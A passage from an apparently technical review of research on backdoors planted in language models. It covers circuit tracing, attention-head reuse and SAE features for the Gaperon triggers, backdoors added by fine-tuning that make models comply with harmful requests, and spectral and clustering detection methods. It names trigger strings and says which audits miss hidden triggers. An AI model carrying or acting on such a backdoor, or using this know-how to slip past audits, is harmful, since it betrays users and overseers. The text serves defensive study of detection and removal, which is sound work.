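The MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect of any single component. Copying its output from the triggered run into the noisy one recovered 62% of the French score, about three times as much as the next component, and the neutral-word figure was within about three points of this. The probes also switched to French at this layer. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger's signal merges with the ordinary French direction in the last layer, and that the same MLP handles both.

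The 62% measures how much of the push towards French passes through the last MLP. It does not mean that most of the backdoor is stored there. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a late component in the triggered run has already received intact input from all the layers before it. Its output therefore includes the results of the earlier gathering, and patching that output copies those results too.

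*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a successful patch shows only one way to change the output. Other components might have the same effect, and the behaviour might survive without the patched one. The practical remedy is to restore the component in a corrupted run and also corrupt it in an intact run. Kulumba and colleagues did both for the final trigger position. For the last MLP they report only the restoration, so the evidence that the backdoor needs this MLP is weaker than the evidence that it needs the position.

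Attention in layer 17 had the second-largest effect, with a recovery of 22%, though this varied widely between prompts (standard deviation 15 points). The researchers then tried setting the layer's attention output to zero, disabling its heads one by one, and patching them, but none of these reliably stopped or produced the French response.

The researchers also blocked attention to the trigger positions at different layers, and found that layers 0 and 17 mattered most. Blocking only the late layers had no effect, but the French response weakened gradually as they extended the block back towards layer 17. This fits poorly with the idea that the signal is fully gathered by layer 7 and then stays at one position. If the block also covered the final trigger position, however, layer 17 may be re-reading the signal already there. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the layer moves the signal around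 within the vector at that position, or begins to convert it into French on some prompts. They have not established which, if either, is right.

The 62% and the 22% each describe the effect of restoring one component while leaving the rest corrupted, and there is no reason for such effects to sum to 100%. The 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30, for example, each scored −5% or lower, which would add up to −130% or lower. Yet the paper adds the 62% and the 22% and attributes the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions.

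### The bottleneck at the final trigger position

To test whether the backdoor needs the final trigger position, Kulumba and colleagues reversed the patching. They took a triggered run, replaced the vector at that position at one layer with the one from the corrupted run, and measured how much of the French score was lost. When the corruption used noise, the loss was more than 100% at every layer, so the score fell below that of the fully corrupted run. When it used neutral words, which they tried at layers 5, 15 and 31, the loss was around 95%.

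They also corrupted the trigger positions from layer 28 onwards. Corrupting the first eight, separately or together, had almost no effect, but corrupting the ninth as well removed the French response completely. They call this a serial bottleneck because the whole signal has to pass through one position.

Some of this follows from how a transformer works. The next word depends only on the final vector at the last position, so corrupting that vector would stop any behaviour, planted or not. In the first few layers, the same corruption just deletes the last piece of the trigger before the attention heads have gathered it. The result at layer 15 is more informative, because the other eight trigger positions are still intact and the heads in the 16 later layers could in principle gather the trigger again. The French response does not come back, so the later layers evidently rely on the signal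 that the early layers assembled.

The vector at the bottleneck carries the trigger's signal along with information the model needs to continue the text sensibly, such as the subject and grammar of the unfinished sentence. Replacing the whole vector to disable the backdoor removes both, and Kulumba and colleagues found that the output could turn into nonsense whichever corruption they used.

The logit difference does not measure this damage. It compares French tokens with English ones, so a model that produces gibberish scores as well as one that continues in good English. The researchers read some of the outputs but did not measure how much of the model's normal ability was lost, and they say this would need a separate benchmark. To find something smaller to remove, Antoun and colleagues split the vector at this position into SAE features.

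The researchers knew which position to corrupt because they had put the trigger there, but for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, any position in any prompt could be the bottleneck.

### The German trigger and other backdoors

Kulumba and colleagues also tried their methods on Gaperon-8B's German trigger, but the patching curves were too noisy to interpret. They attribute this to the small amount of German in the pretraining data, which may have left the model too weak in the language for a clear circuit to appear. In the tests reported in *Gaperon*, though, the German trigger worked almost as often as the French one. So these methods can fail on a highly reliable backdoor even when the researchers know the trigger and the same methods have worked on a similar backdoor in the same model.

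Lasnier and colleagues found evidence of the early gathering for both triggers and in all three model sizes. The hidden signal in the middle layers and the readout by the last MLP have been mapped in detail only for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Other backdoors could differ at each stage. A single-token trigger would leave little information to gather. A response such as harmful compliance may not be visible in the next word, so researchers could not score it with two lists of tokens, and the last MLP might play a smaller part. Kulumba and colleagues add that a backdoor introduced by fine-tuning, the kind used in most detection tests, may produce an entirely different circuit.

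The trigger's position could also change the circuit. All of these prompts ended with the trigger, so the signal was already at the position where the model predicts the next word. In a chat assistant, the user's message may continue after the trigger, and the software usually adds a few tokens to mark the start of the reply. Attention would then have to carry the signal a second time, to the position where the reply begins.

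## Whether a backdoor borrows existing circuits

Gaperon-8B writes French when the preceding text calls for it and when the trigger appears. The backdoor could use separate components to produce French, or it could redirect the components the model normally uses. Antoun and colleagues call such redirection a hijack.

A backdoor would be easier to find and remove if it were a separate module. Its components would be almost inactive on ordinary text, so their activity on a triggered prompt would stand out, and a developer could remove them without harming the model. Even without the trigger, an auditor might notice components that never seem to activate. If the backdoor uses the model's existing components, they are also active on ordinary text. Their activity on a triggered prompt may then look normal, and removing them damages whatever else they do.

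### Trigger heads and language heads

In all three sizes of Gaperon, Lasnier and colleagues compared the attention heads that matter for the trigger with those that matter for ordinary changes of language. They took 1,000 English web passages from after the models' training cutoff and split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and its continuation. Another language model translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

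To rank the trigger heads, they ran each model on English contexts followed by either the real trigger or one of the ten fake ones. They replaced the output of a single head in a fake-trigger run with that head's average output over all the real-trigger runs. The head's score was the resulting change in the log probability of y, the first token of the translated continuation:

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

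To rank the language heads, they left out the triggers and compared each context in the target language with the same context in English, again scoring the first token of the translated continuation. Averaging a head's output over many passages removes most of what is specific to each passage and leaves what the passages share, such as their language.

They then took the ten highest-scoring heads from each ranking and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

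J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the 8B model, the two lists of ten heads for German shared six. They contained 14 different heads in total, so the index was 6/14, or 0.43. For French, the lists shared five heads, so the index was 5/15, or 0.33. Across all three model sizes and both languages, the lists shared between three and six heads, and the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43.

Gaperon-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average, giving an index below 0.01. This baseline is slightly too low, because the strongest trigger heads in this model are mostly in the upper third of the layers. Two random lists drawn only from that third would still share only about 0.3 heads on average.

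The overlap is real, but both rankings score a head by how much it raises the probability of the same French word. A head that helps produce French will tend to rank high in both, regardless of how the signal reached it. The result is therefore good evidence about the backdoor's last stage, where the model produces French, but much weaker evidence about how the model recognises the trigger.

Italian and Spanish served as controls because neither has a trigger in Gaperon. Many of the same heads still matter for these languages, so the poisoning probably did not create those heads. Another control without any change of language, such as a switch from prose to program code, would have shown whether the shared heads are specific to language or matter for any large change in the next word.

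Lasnier and colleagues also compared the average output of each model's most strongly shared head after the trigger with its average output on ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The head's outputs for French and German were closer to unrelated. The 0.37 was for French in the 8B model, the backdoor with the best-studied circuit. At that similarity, only about 14% of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so even this head's output is mostly different after the trigger.

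The two triggers also share heads with each other, and they share more in larger models. The index between the French and German trigger heads rises from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.33 and then 0.43 in the largest. Antoun and colleagues found a similar trend in SAE features. In the smallest model, no feature was strongly selective for both triggers, but the 8B model had such features in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare.

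### Disabling the shared heads

If the backdoor depends on the shared heads, disabling them should weaken it. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by disabling either the shared heads or the same number of random heads, then measuring the perplexity of the translated continuation. For German, disabling the shared heads raised perplexity by roughly 0.2 to 50 more than disabling random heads did, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. The effect was much smaller in the 8B model than in the other two, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this.

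Disabling the shared heads had a noticeable effect on French only in the smallest model. In the 8B and 24B models, it made almost no difference to triggered or ordinary French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has several ways of producing it, and the others compensate when one is disabled. This would also explain how restoring a head can help even though removing it does no harm. But it means that the evidence that the backdoor borrows French circuits comes only from the patching results, because the larger models can apparently continue in French without the shared heads.

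The measure may also understate the effect. Perplexity scores each word given the correct words before it, so after the first word or two the model can predict French from the preceding French text, without the trigger. A more direct test would disable the heads, let the model write its own continuation, and count how often it still switches language.

Both results are discouraging for a developer who wants to remove the backdoor. Disabling the shared heads would damage the model's handling of ordinary German along with the German backdoor, and would probably leave the French backdoor in place.

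### How this fits with the hidden signal

Language probes found no French in the middle layers on triggered prompts, but the evidence that the backdoor uses the model's French heads mostly concerns other layers. In the 8B model, the trigger's signal forms at the last trigger token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers. The probes miss it most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and the three heads that Lasnier and colleagues identify as shared between the trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30. The signal may therefore be represented differently from ordinary French until it reaches the components that normally produce French.

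Antoun and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The feature that best identified triggered French prompts after the last layer mainly raised the scores of common French words. We would expect this if little remained by then except the ordinary signal to write French.

The late heads may still be less important than the last MLP, since restoring that MLP recovered 62% of the French score. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it handles both triggered and ordinary French. However, they only compared activations on ordinary French sentences and did not repeat the patching on them. Patching the same MLP between an ordinary English prompt and an ordinary French one would test the claim directly.

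Layer 17 may contain circuitry specific to the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues found an unexplained effect of attention there. Lasnier and colleagues found that one head in that layer ranks highly for both the French and the German trigger, and it is not one of the three heads they single out as shared with ordinary French. This evidence is tentative, because disabling the heads in layer 17 one by one did not reliably stop the backdoor.

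A backdoor has to reuse some existing circuits near the output, because triggered and ordinary French share the same vocabulary. It also needs some new circuits near the input, since the model must learn to recognise a string that means nothing elsewhere. The question is therefore how early the reuse starts. Models of all three sizes recognise the trigger early. The 24B model still needs only its first four to seven layers to do so, which suggests that recognition may take a roughly fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share of them. The smallest model's German trigger is an exception, because its signal first appears at an earlier trigger token and moves to the last one only around layer 12.

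Lasnier and colleagues argue that methods that look for abnormal activations would miss backdoors of this kind, but they did not test such a method. Their claim is plausible for the last layers, but it doesn't follow for the middle ones, where the signal may not resemble anything in ordinary text. They propose monitoring the heads behind known behaviours instead. Since the French heads are active on all French text, the monitor would have to raise an alarm only when they are active and nothing in the prompt calls for French. The auditor would also have to suspect a change of language beforehand, which a blind audit rules out.

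### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

Some backdoors from fine-tuning look much more like separate modules. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse any request that begins with three pseudo-Latin words. They used LoRA, which keeps the model's own weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. Removing 0.42% of the model's neurons (here, single outputs of its weight matrices) then cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, and to 0.4% on a different set of prompts. The model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. A backdoor triggered by poetic style was harder to remove, and afterwards still worked on 15% of prompts like those in training and 30% of others.

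Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoors use specialised circuits separate from the model's normal abilities. However, their search was given the trigger, and it favoured separate circuits because it penalised overlap between the backdoor circuit and the rest of the model. Their results are also consistent with some reuse of existing circuits. The circuit that could produce the refusals by itself contained 1.7% of the neurons, and its overlap with the cleaned model was also 1.7%, so nearly all of it remained after the cleaning. The few neurons they removed may only have linked the trigger to circuits that the model needs anyway.

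The size of a circuit also depends on how the attacker trains the model. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) taught small Gemma and Qwen models to answer with a repeated hateful phrase when a prompt began with a certain tag. They used the same data to train ordinary LoRA adapters and sparse ones, in which only a few units can act on each token. They looked for the smallest set of units that was necessary for the backdoor and sufficient to produce it. With a nine-layer adapter on Gemma-2-2B, the median set made up 69% of the ordinary adapter and 7% of the sparse one. After removing the set, the model kept 28% of the instruction-following ability gained in fine-tuning with the ordinary adapter, and 98% with the sparse one.

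Across all the configurations Masiak and colleagues compared, the median circuit size for ordinary LoRA ranged from 41% to 97% of the adapter. In most of these configurations, deleting a random set of units of the same size also stopped the backdoor, so the search had not identified units specific to it. They looked for circuits only within the adapter and leave open how much the backdoor relies on circuits in the original model.

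Other studies disagree about which components matter most. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that MLPs mattered most in backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Lasnier and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Baker and Babu-Saheer compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found changes in attention in the later layers. The poison must have been added in further training, since Qwen2.5-3B is a finished public model. Lasnier and colleagues object that comparing two models does not separate the trigger's circuit from everything else that the poisoning changed.

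Triggers can also produce unusual attention patterns. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that they make certain heads attend in a highly uniform way from token to token, and Microsoft's scanner uses another unusual pattern. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), forcing a single head in a critical layer to attend equally to all earlier positions reduced attack success by 38% to 60%. In Gaperon-8B, restoring any single early head recovered no more than about 3% of the French score. Because that experiment restored heads rather than removing them, the smaller figure doesn't show that Gaperon's circuit is more spread out.

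The kind of trigger also affects which weights a backdoor changes. In experiments from July 2026, researchers used LoRA to teach a small code model to insert malicious lines when it saw either a particular comment or a change to the code's structure, such as a renamed variable. Training on comments mostly changed attention weights, while training on structural triggers mostly changed MLP weights. Most models trained on one structural trigger also reacted to others they had never seen, as if they had learned to respond to odd-looking code in general. Only one of the five structural triggers, the renamed variable, had a clearly diffuse circuit, although the researchers describe the structural circuits in general as diffuse. Disabling layers one at a time showed that 19 of the 20 layers mattered for the renamed variable, 8 to 14 for the other structural triggers, and 11 to 13 for the comments.

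### Harmful requests that come to resemble harmless ones

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, offer evidence that a more dangerous backdoor reuses existing circuits. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a finished assistant, to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. In layer 1, the activations for these requests were close to those for harmful requests without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21 they had shifted towards the activations for harmless requests, and in layer 31 they were closer to the harmless ones than to the harmful ones.

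Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. If so, the backdoor reuses the model's ordinary helpfulness. The similarity in layer 31 is weak evidence for this, because the model is about to begin a helpful answer in both cases, and activations in such a late layer largely reflect the next word. The shift in the middle layers is stronger evidence. A useful test would be whether an ordinary jailbreak causes the same shift in a clean model. If it does, the pattern would indicate compliance in general rather than a backdoor.

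These backdoors also depended much less on the exact trigger than Gaperon's did. In one Llama model, the full trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of the test prompts and the fragment "agic" on 52%. In a Qwen model, however, the full trigger worked on 50% and "gic" on only 6%, which counts against Li and colleagues' inference that the trigger's exact form hardly matters. Training on harmful answers can weaken refusals in general, so we need the success rate without any trigger to interpret these numbers.

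Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors from pretraining also borrow existing circuits. They could repeat their comparison of attention heads on a backdoor for harmful compliance planted during pretraining. But the backdoor would first have to survive safety training, and the one Zhang and colleagues planted did not measurably survive it.

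## Which features detect the trigger and which control the response

Replacing the whole vector at the final trigger position stops Gaperon-8B from switching to French, but it can also turn the output into nonsense. Antoun and colleagues used SAEs to look for a smaller part of that vector to remove. They tested whether features were active on triggered prompts and inactive on other text, whether removing them kept the model in English despite the trigger, and whether adding them made the model switch language without the trigger. Many of the features that best detected the trigger had neither effect on the model's language.

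### From an activation to features

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strength of each feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths. Antoun and colleagues mainly used a design from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). For an activation x, the encoder gives each feature j a score zⱼ and a strength hⱼ:

zⱼ = eⱼ · x + aⱼ

hⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ > θⱼ, otherwise 0

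The SAE learns the vector eⱼ, the number aⱼ and the threshold θⱼ in training. The threshold switches a feature off when its score is only slightly positive and leaves stronger scores unchanged. The decoder then adds up the directions dⱼ of the active features, plus a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼ

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Many earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the feature strengths instead of the number of features, which makes the strengths too small and the reconstruction worse.

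No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) uses "dark matter" for the reconstruction error x − x̂, the difference between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂. If the trigger's signal ends up in this error, no feature in the dictionary will reveal it.

Antoun and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of a layer's attention heads and MLP. They trained each SAE on 4 billion tokens of Gaperon's pretraining mixture, in which triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the data. In an enriched version, they raised this share to 1%.

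### Ranking the detectors

To find detectors, they compared three sets of text for each language:

- 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate English into that language
- 100,000 samples of the pretraining mixture, with all triggers removed

A feature scored a hit if it was active at the last token of the trigger, and a false alarm if it was active in the other two sets. Precision P is the share of its activations that were hits, and recall R is the share of triggered prompts it caught. The researchers ranked features by F1, which is high only if both are high:

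F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The pretraining samples contain plenty of French, so they help identify features that respond to French in general. They are less useful for identifying features that respond to an upcoming switch from English to French, because such switches are rare in ordinary text. Such a feature would look like a trigger detector, because it would be active on nearly every triggered prompt and on little else. Translation requests reveal the difference, because they also lead the model from English into French, but without the trigger. However, an auditor would choose translation requests as a control only after learning that the backdoor's response is a change of language.

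None of the three sets contained near-miss prompts, such as English text followed by a pseudo-Latin string other than the trigger. A feature with a perfect score may therefore activate on any pseudo-Latin string, not just the planted trigger.

### Testing for control

From each SAE, Antoun and colleagues tested up to ten of the highest-ranked features, all with an F1 above 0.05. To test suppression, they replaced the activation with a reconstruction that left out this set S of features:

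x̂ without S = b + Σ(j∉S) hⱼ dⱼ

They then measured how far the rate of French or German output on 100 triggered prompts fell from its level with the full SAE reconstruction. They counted a result only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the full reconstruction. Otherwise the SAE itself had broken the backdoor, and the test could not show how removing features affected it.

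To test induction, or steering, they added a feature's direction to the activation on 100 English prompts without a trigger:

x′ = x + α mⱼ dⱼ

Here α is a strength between 0.5 and 4, and mⱼ is an estimate of the feature's largest activation on prompts without the trigger. A program then identified the language of each continuation.

With this choice of mⱼ, steering will fail on the features that detect the trigger best, unless the software sets a minimum. A perfect detector is never active without the trigger, so its mⱼ should be about zero and the formula adds almost nothing. The suppression test does not have this problem.

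### Detectors everywhere, control in the residual stream

The clearest results come from layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, with SAEs trained on the enriched data. Each figure below is the best of four SAEs, so figures in the same row may come from different SAEs.

| Trigger | Where the SAE was trained | F1 of best detector | Target language after steering | Fall after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
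| French | Attention | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.0 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.0 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.0 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.0 | 0% | 92 points |

The strongest French results come from a single SAE. Its best detector had a precision of 0.998, or about ten false alarms per 5,000 hits. Removing the selected features cut French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the continuations were then in English. Steering with one of the selected features, not necessarily the best detector, produced French on 89% of prompts without a trigger. For example, the model continued a prompt about remote due diligence with the English word "surmount" and then discussed the subject in French.

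The contrast between the three sites fits the circuit that Kulumba and colleagues traced. By layer 15 the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream, and the layer's attention and MLP each add just one more output to the stream. A feature in either output can react to the signal, but removing the feature leaves the signal in the stream.

Attention and MLP features could still control the backdoor, because Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on attention and MLP outputs in this model only at layers 15 and 26. The heads that gather the signal are mostly in earlier layers, and the MLP with the largest measured effect is in the last layer. Those are the places to look for controlling features outside the residual stream.

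The results also depend heavily on the SAE. With a dictionary four times as large, trained on the same residual stream, removing the selected features still left 28% of continuations in French. Only 47% were in English, and the other quarter were in neither language. Steering with this SAE produced French only 4% of the time. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn dictionaries of several sizes nested inside each other, also reached an F1 of 1.0 for French, but removing their features lowered the French rate by at most 6 points. If one SAE contains no controlling feature, another SAE for the same layer still might.

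In clean models too, the features that detect an input often don't control the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma models and found that features closely tied to the input rarely had a clear effect on the output. One feature was active on the word "primary", but strongly amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Selecting features by their effect on the output improved steering two to three times. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE steering can match a fine-tuning baseline when researchers label the features differently. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best for steering.

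Antoun and colleagues chose which features to test by their F1 score for detecting the trigger, so they never tested features that control the response but detect the trigger poorly. Searching for features by their effect on the response might reveal more control than they found.

A feature that controls the response may not be one of the model's own units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose decoder directions were random and fixed still did well at editing a model's behaviour. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to disable a backdoor, but a comparison with random directions would make the Gaperon results easier to interpret.

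### Why steering fails for German

Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because the pretraining data contained so little German. They argue that removing a feature can disrupt a German response already under way, but adding one direction is not enough to start one. Their results with SAEs trained on different data suggest another explanation. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model. Its last two rows leave out the Matryoshka SAEs, because steering with them produced German at most 5% of the time.

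| Triggered examples in the SAE's training data | French after steering | Fall in French | German after steering | Fall in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | not testable | 93% | not testable |
| 0.02% | 95% | 38 points | 7% | 2 points |
| 1% | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

Steering with a single feature from one SAE, found without any triggered examples, made the model write German on 93% of English prompts. So the model's limited German can't explain why steering failed with the other SAEs.

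The way the researchers selected and scaled features may explain it better. An SAE trained on text with many triggers can learn features for the trigger itself, which then rank highest. Removing these features works well, but they are almost inactive on ordinary prompts, so mⱼ is close to zero and steering adds very little. An SAE trained without the trigger lacks these features, so its top candidates are more likely to be features for German, which are active on ordinary text and therefore steered strongly.

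French steering worked in all three conditions, but this may have a similar cause. In the enriched SAE that steered best, the French ranking had a second feature with an F1 above 0.5, while the German ranking did not. About half of the second French feature's activations were false alarms, so its mⱼ was well above zero. Repeating the steering with mⱼ measured on triggered prompts would test this explanation.

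In Gaperon's smallest model, steering also differed sharply from removing features in how strongly it affected the response. With SAEs trained on the normal mixture, steering at layer 8 produced French on 98% of prompts, while removing features lowered the triggered rate by only 5 points. At layer 12, removing features lowered the rate of German by 86 points, but steering produced German only 4% of the time.

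Backdoors from fine-tuning show the same split. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) tested SAE features in backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a jailbreak backdoor by 89%, but amplifying it on clean prompts produced the harmful response only 2% of the time. Another feature induced a false sentiment label on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it had no effect on the backdoor.

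### Shared features and the last layer

In the SAE with the strongest French results, the same feature ranked first for both the French and the German trigger. The ranking for each trigger did not count activity on the other trigger as a false alarm, so one feature could score almost perfectly on both. This feature may respond to something the triggers have in common, such as their pseudo-Latin form, or to a signal to change language. In either case, some other part of the activation must determine which language the model switches to.

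Because the 8B model had such shared features and the 1B model had none, Antoun and colleagues infer that the larger model contains a reusable component for detecting triggers. This is weak evidence of a trend with scale, because they compared only two models and used SAEs of different sizes for each. They also tried to train SAEs on Gaperon-24B, at several layers and with many settings, but training did not converge reliably and the compute required limited further attempts. We therefore don't know whether features in the largest model divide into the same roles.

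Features at the end of the 8B model mostly reflect a choice of language the model has already made. The best French detector after layer 31, which promotes common French words, was active on 95% of triggered prompts but had a precision of only 19%. Steering with any of the three candidates at this layer produced French at most 3% of the time. Removing all three left the triggered rate slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%.

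Antoun and colleagues also estimated each feature's influence by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the French score, which approximates the effect of removing the feature and takes less computation. Alone, this estimate would have been misleading, because all three layer-31 candidates appeared important. They do contribute to the French logits, but many other features may contribute too, so removing these three is not enough to change the language.

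### SAEs that never saw the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still train SAEs on ordinary text. To imitate this, Antoun and colleagues removed every text containing a trigger from the SAEs' training data. The model still had both backdoors.

The features from these SAEs that steered the model into French and German, at rates of 91% and 93%, are not evidence of a backdoor. Gaperon can write both languages without a trigger, so we should expect an SAE to learn features for them. A clean bilingual model would probably have similar features, and training the same SAEs on one would be a useful control.

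The SAEs also contained fairly good detectors. At layer 15, the best French detector was an attention feature with an F1 of 0.82, and the best German one was an MLP feature with an F1 of 0.91. Evidently, features learned entirely from other text can respond to the trigger.

F1 falls as the trigger becomes rarer, so these scores would be much lower in real use. If the French detector caught all 5,000 triggered prompts, its F1 of 0.82 means it also raised about 2,200 false alarms. With only five triggered prompts in the same test, it would raise more than 400 false alarms for every hit, and its F1 would fall below 0.01. Even the near-perfect detector from the enriched SAE would then raise two false alarms for every hit.

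Suppression was harder to test. When the researchers passed activations through the SAEs that had worked well for steering, the rate of French on triggered prompts fell to 16% and the rate of German to zero, before they had removed any features. Reconstruction alone had largely destroyed the backdoor, so the researchers could not tell from these runs whether any feature in the dictionary carried it.

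One explanation is that the dictionary had no direction for the trigger's signal, so the signal ended up in the reconstruction error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) presents a simple mathematical model in which an SAE with N features learns the N most frequent features in its data, so a trigger that never appears there would not get one. A larger dictionary may not help much with rare triggers. In one of the paper's simulations, a single common feature with many dimensions took up most of the dictionary, and an SAE with room for 100 million features found only 3 million. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way.

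An experiment on refusals shows the effect of missing data more directly. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on web text and another on chat data, using activations from the same small chat model. They then tried to reconstruct the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A single feature from the chat SAE did this better than 32 from the web SAE. The closest web feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, which are more common in web text than harmful requests are. Similarly, an SAE trained without the trigger may learn features for French and German but not for the rule that connects them to three Latin words.

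But missing data can't fully explain the failed reconstructions. Two of the four residual-stream SAEs trained on the enriched data also eliminated the French backdoor and cut the German rate to 11% and 33%. Both were trained on many triggers and contained perfect detectors. An SAE can therefore detect the trigger and still reconstruct the activation too poorly for the backdoor to work.

The researchers could avoid this by subtracting only the selected features from the original activation:

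x′ = x − Σ(j∈S) hⱼ dⱼ

The gradient estimates already include the SAE's reconstruction error. Keeping that error when suppressing features would let the backdoor work normally until a feature is removed, so the SAEs trained without the trigger could be tested.

At layer 26, some reconstructions preserved the backdoor. Removing features found by SAEs trained without the trigger lowered the rate of French from 75% to 39%, and of German from 92% to 39%. The best French detector at this layer had an F1 of only 0.17, so the removed features were probably also active on much other text. Removing them might also harm ordinary French or German, and testing this would show whether they are specific to the backdoor.

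The researchers ranked the features on triggered prompts and knew that the response was a change of language, so this was not a blind audit. A dictionary learned from clean text can contain features that respond to the trigger or change the language, but the experiment does not show that an auditor could pick them out from tens of thousands of others. Steering with each feature separately would reveal the French and German ones, but they would not look suspicious in a multilingual model.

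An auditor who knows the response can use it to look for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B toy backdoors, such as refusing to answer whenever a prompt mentions fruit. They searched for steering vectors that produce the known response, then compared these vectors with SAE features to identify the trigger. Their best method worked reliably in these toy settings, but the results may not extend to triggers such as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". An SAE probably has a feature for a common concept like fruit, but is unlikely to have one for that phrase if it was trained without it.

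## Looking for outliers among activations

Outlier tests look for inputs whose activations differ markedly from those of the other inputs. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the response it causes, but some of the inputs have to contain the trigger. An auditor with the training data already has such inputs in the poisoned documents.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed an outlier test for image classifiers, whose training pictures each carry a label. The attacker might put a small mark on pictures of planes and label them as birds. The auditor trains a classifier on the suspect data, then takes these steps for each label:

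1. Run all the pictures with that label through the classifier and collect their activations from a late layer.
2. Subtract the average activation from each one.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred activations vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Score each picture by how far it lies from the average along v, squared: τᵢ = ((xᵢ − x̄) · v)².
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores.

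The auditor then trains a new classifier on the remaining pictures. The method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and it removes 1.5 times that many from every label, including labels with no poisoned pictures.

The poisoned pictures separate because the classifier has to treat the mark as strong enough evidence for "bird" to outweigh everything that looks like a plane. Training therefore amplifies what these pictures have in common. The same test failed on raw pixels, where the mark is too faint.

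Tran and colleagues used a dataset with 5,000 pictures per label and added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a single label. After they filtered the data and retrained the classifier, the attack usually succeeded about as rarely as on a classifier trained on clean data. In the worst run they report, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. A filter may therefore not need to catch every poisoned example, as long as too few remain for the model to learn the backdoor.

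### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also examined one label at a time. They took activations from the last hidden layer, compressed each to ten numbers, and split them into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The model gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons, so their activations should fall into different clusters.

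One of their tests used film reviews. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative, until these made up about 10% of the reviews labelled negative. The method perfectly separated the 4,798 genuine negative reviews from the 479 poisoned ones. An automatic summary of the smaller cluster's topics listed the signature first, so in this case the auditor would have found the trigger too.

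K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the auditor has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Cluster size is an imperfect guide, because some clean labels split 70/30. Measuring how well the clusters separate was also imperfect, since two of the ten poisoned labels scored no higher than some clean ones. The most reliable check was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and see how it classified the removed examples. The new model gave most poisoned examples their original label, such as "positive" for the altered reviews.

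Both methods rely on class labels and on poison making up a sizeable share of one class. Chen and colleagues mostly tested shares of 10% to 33%. In their road-sign data, they could not plant a backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so that experiment couldn't test the method on rarer poison. Researchers still compute spectral signatures separately for each class. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does this for models of program code, where 1% poison is enough for a fully effective attack, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) does it for models that several parties train together.

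### Why the signal fades in pretraining data

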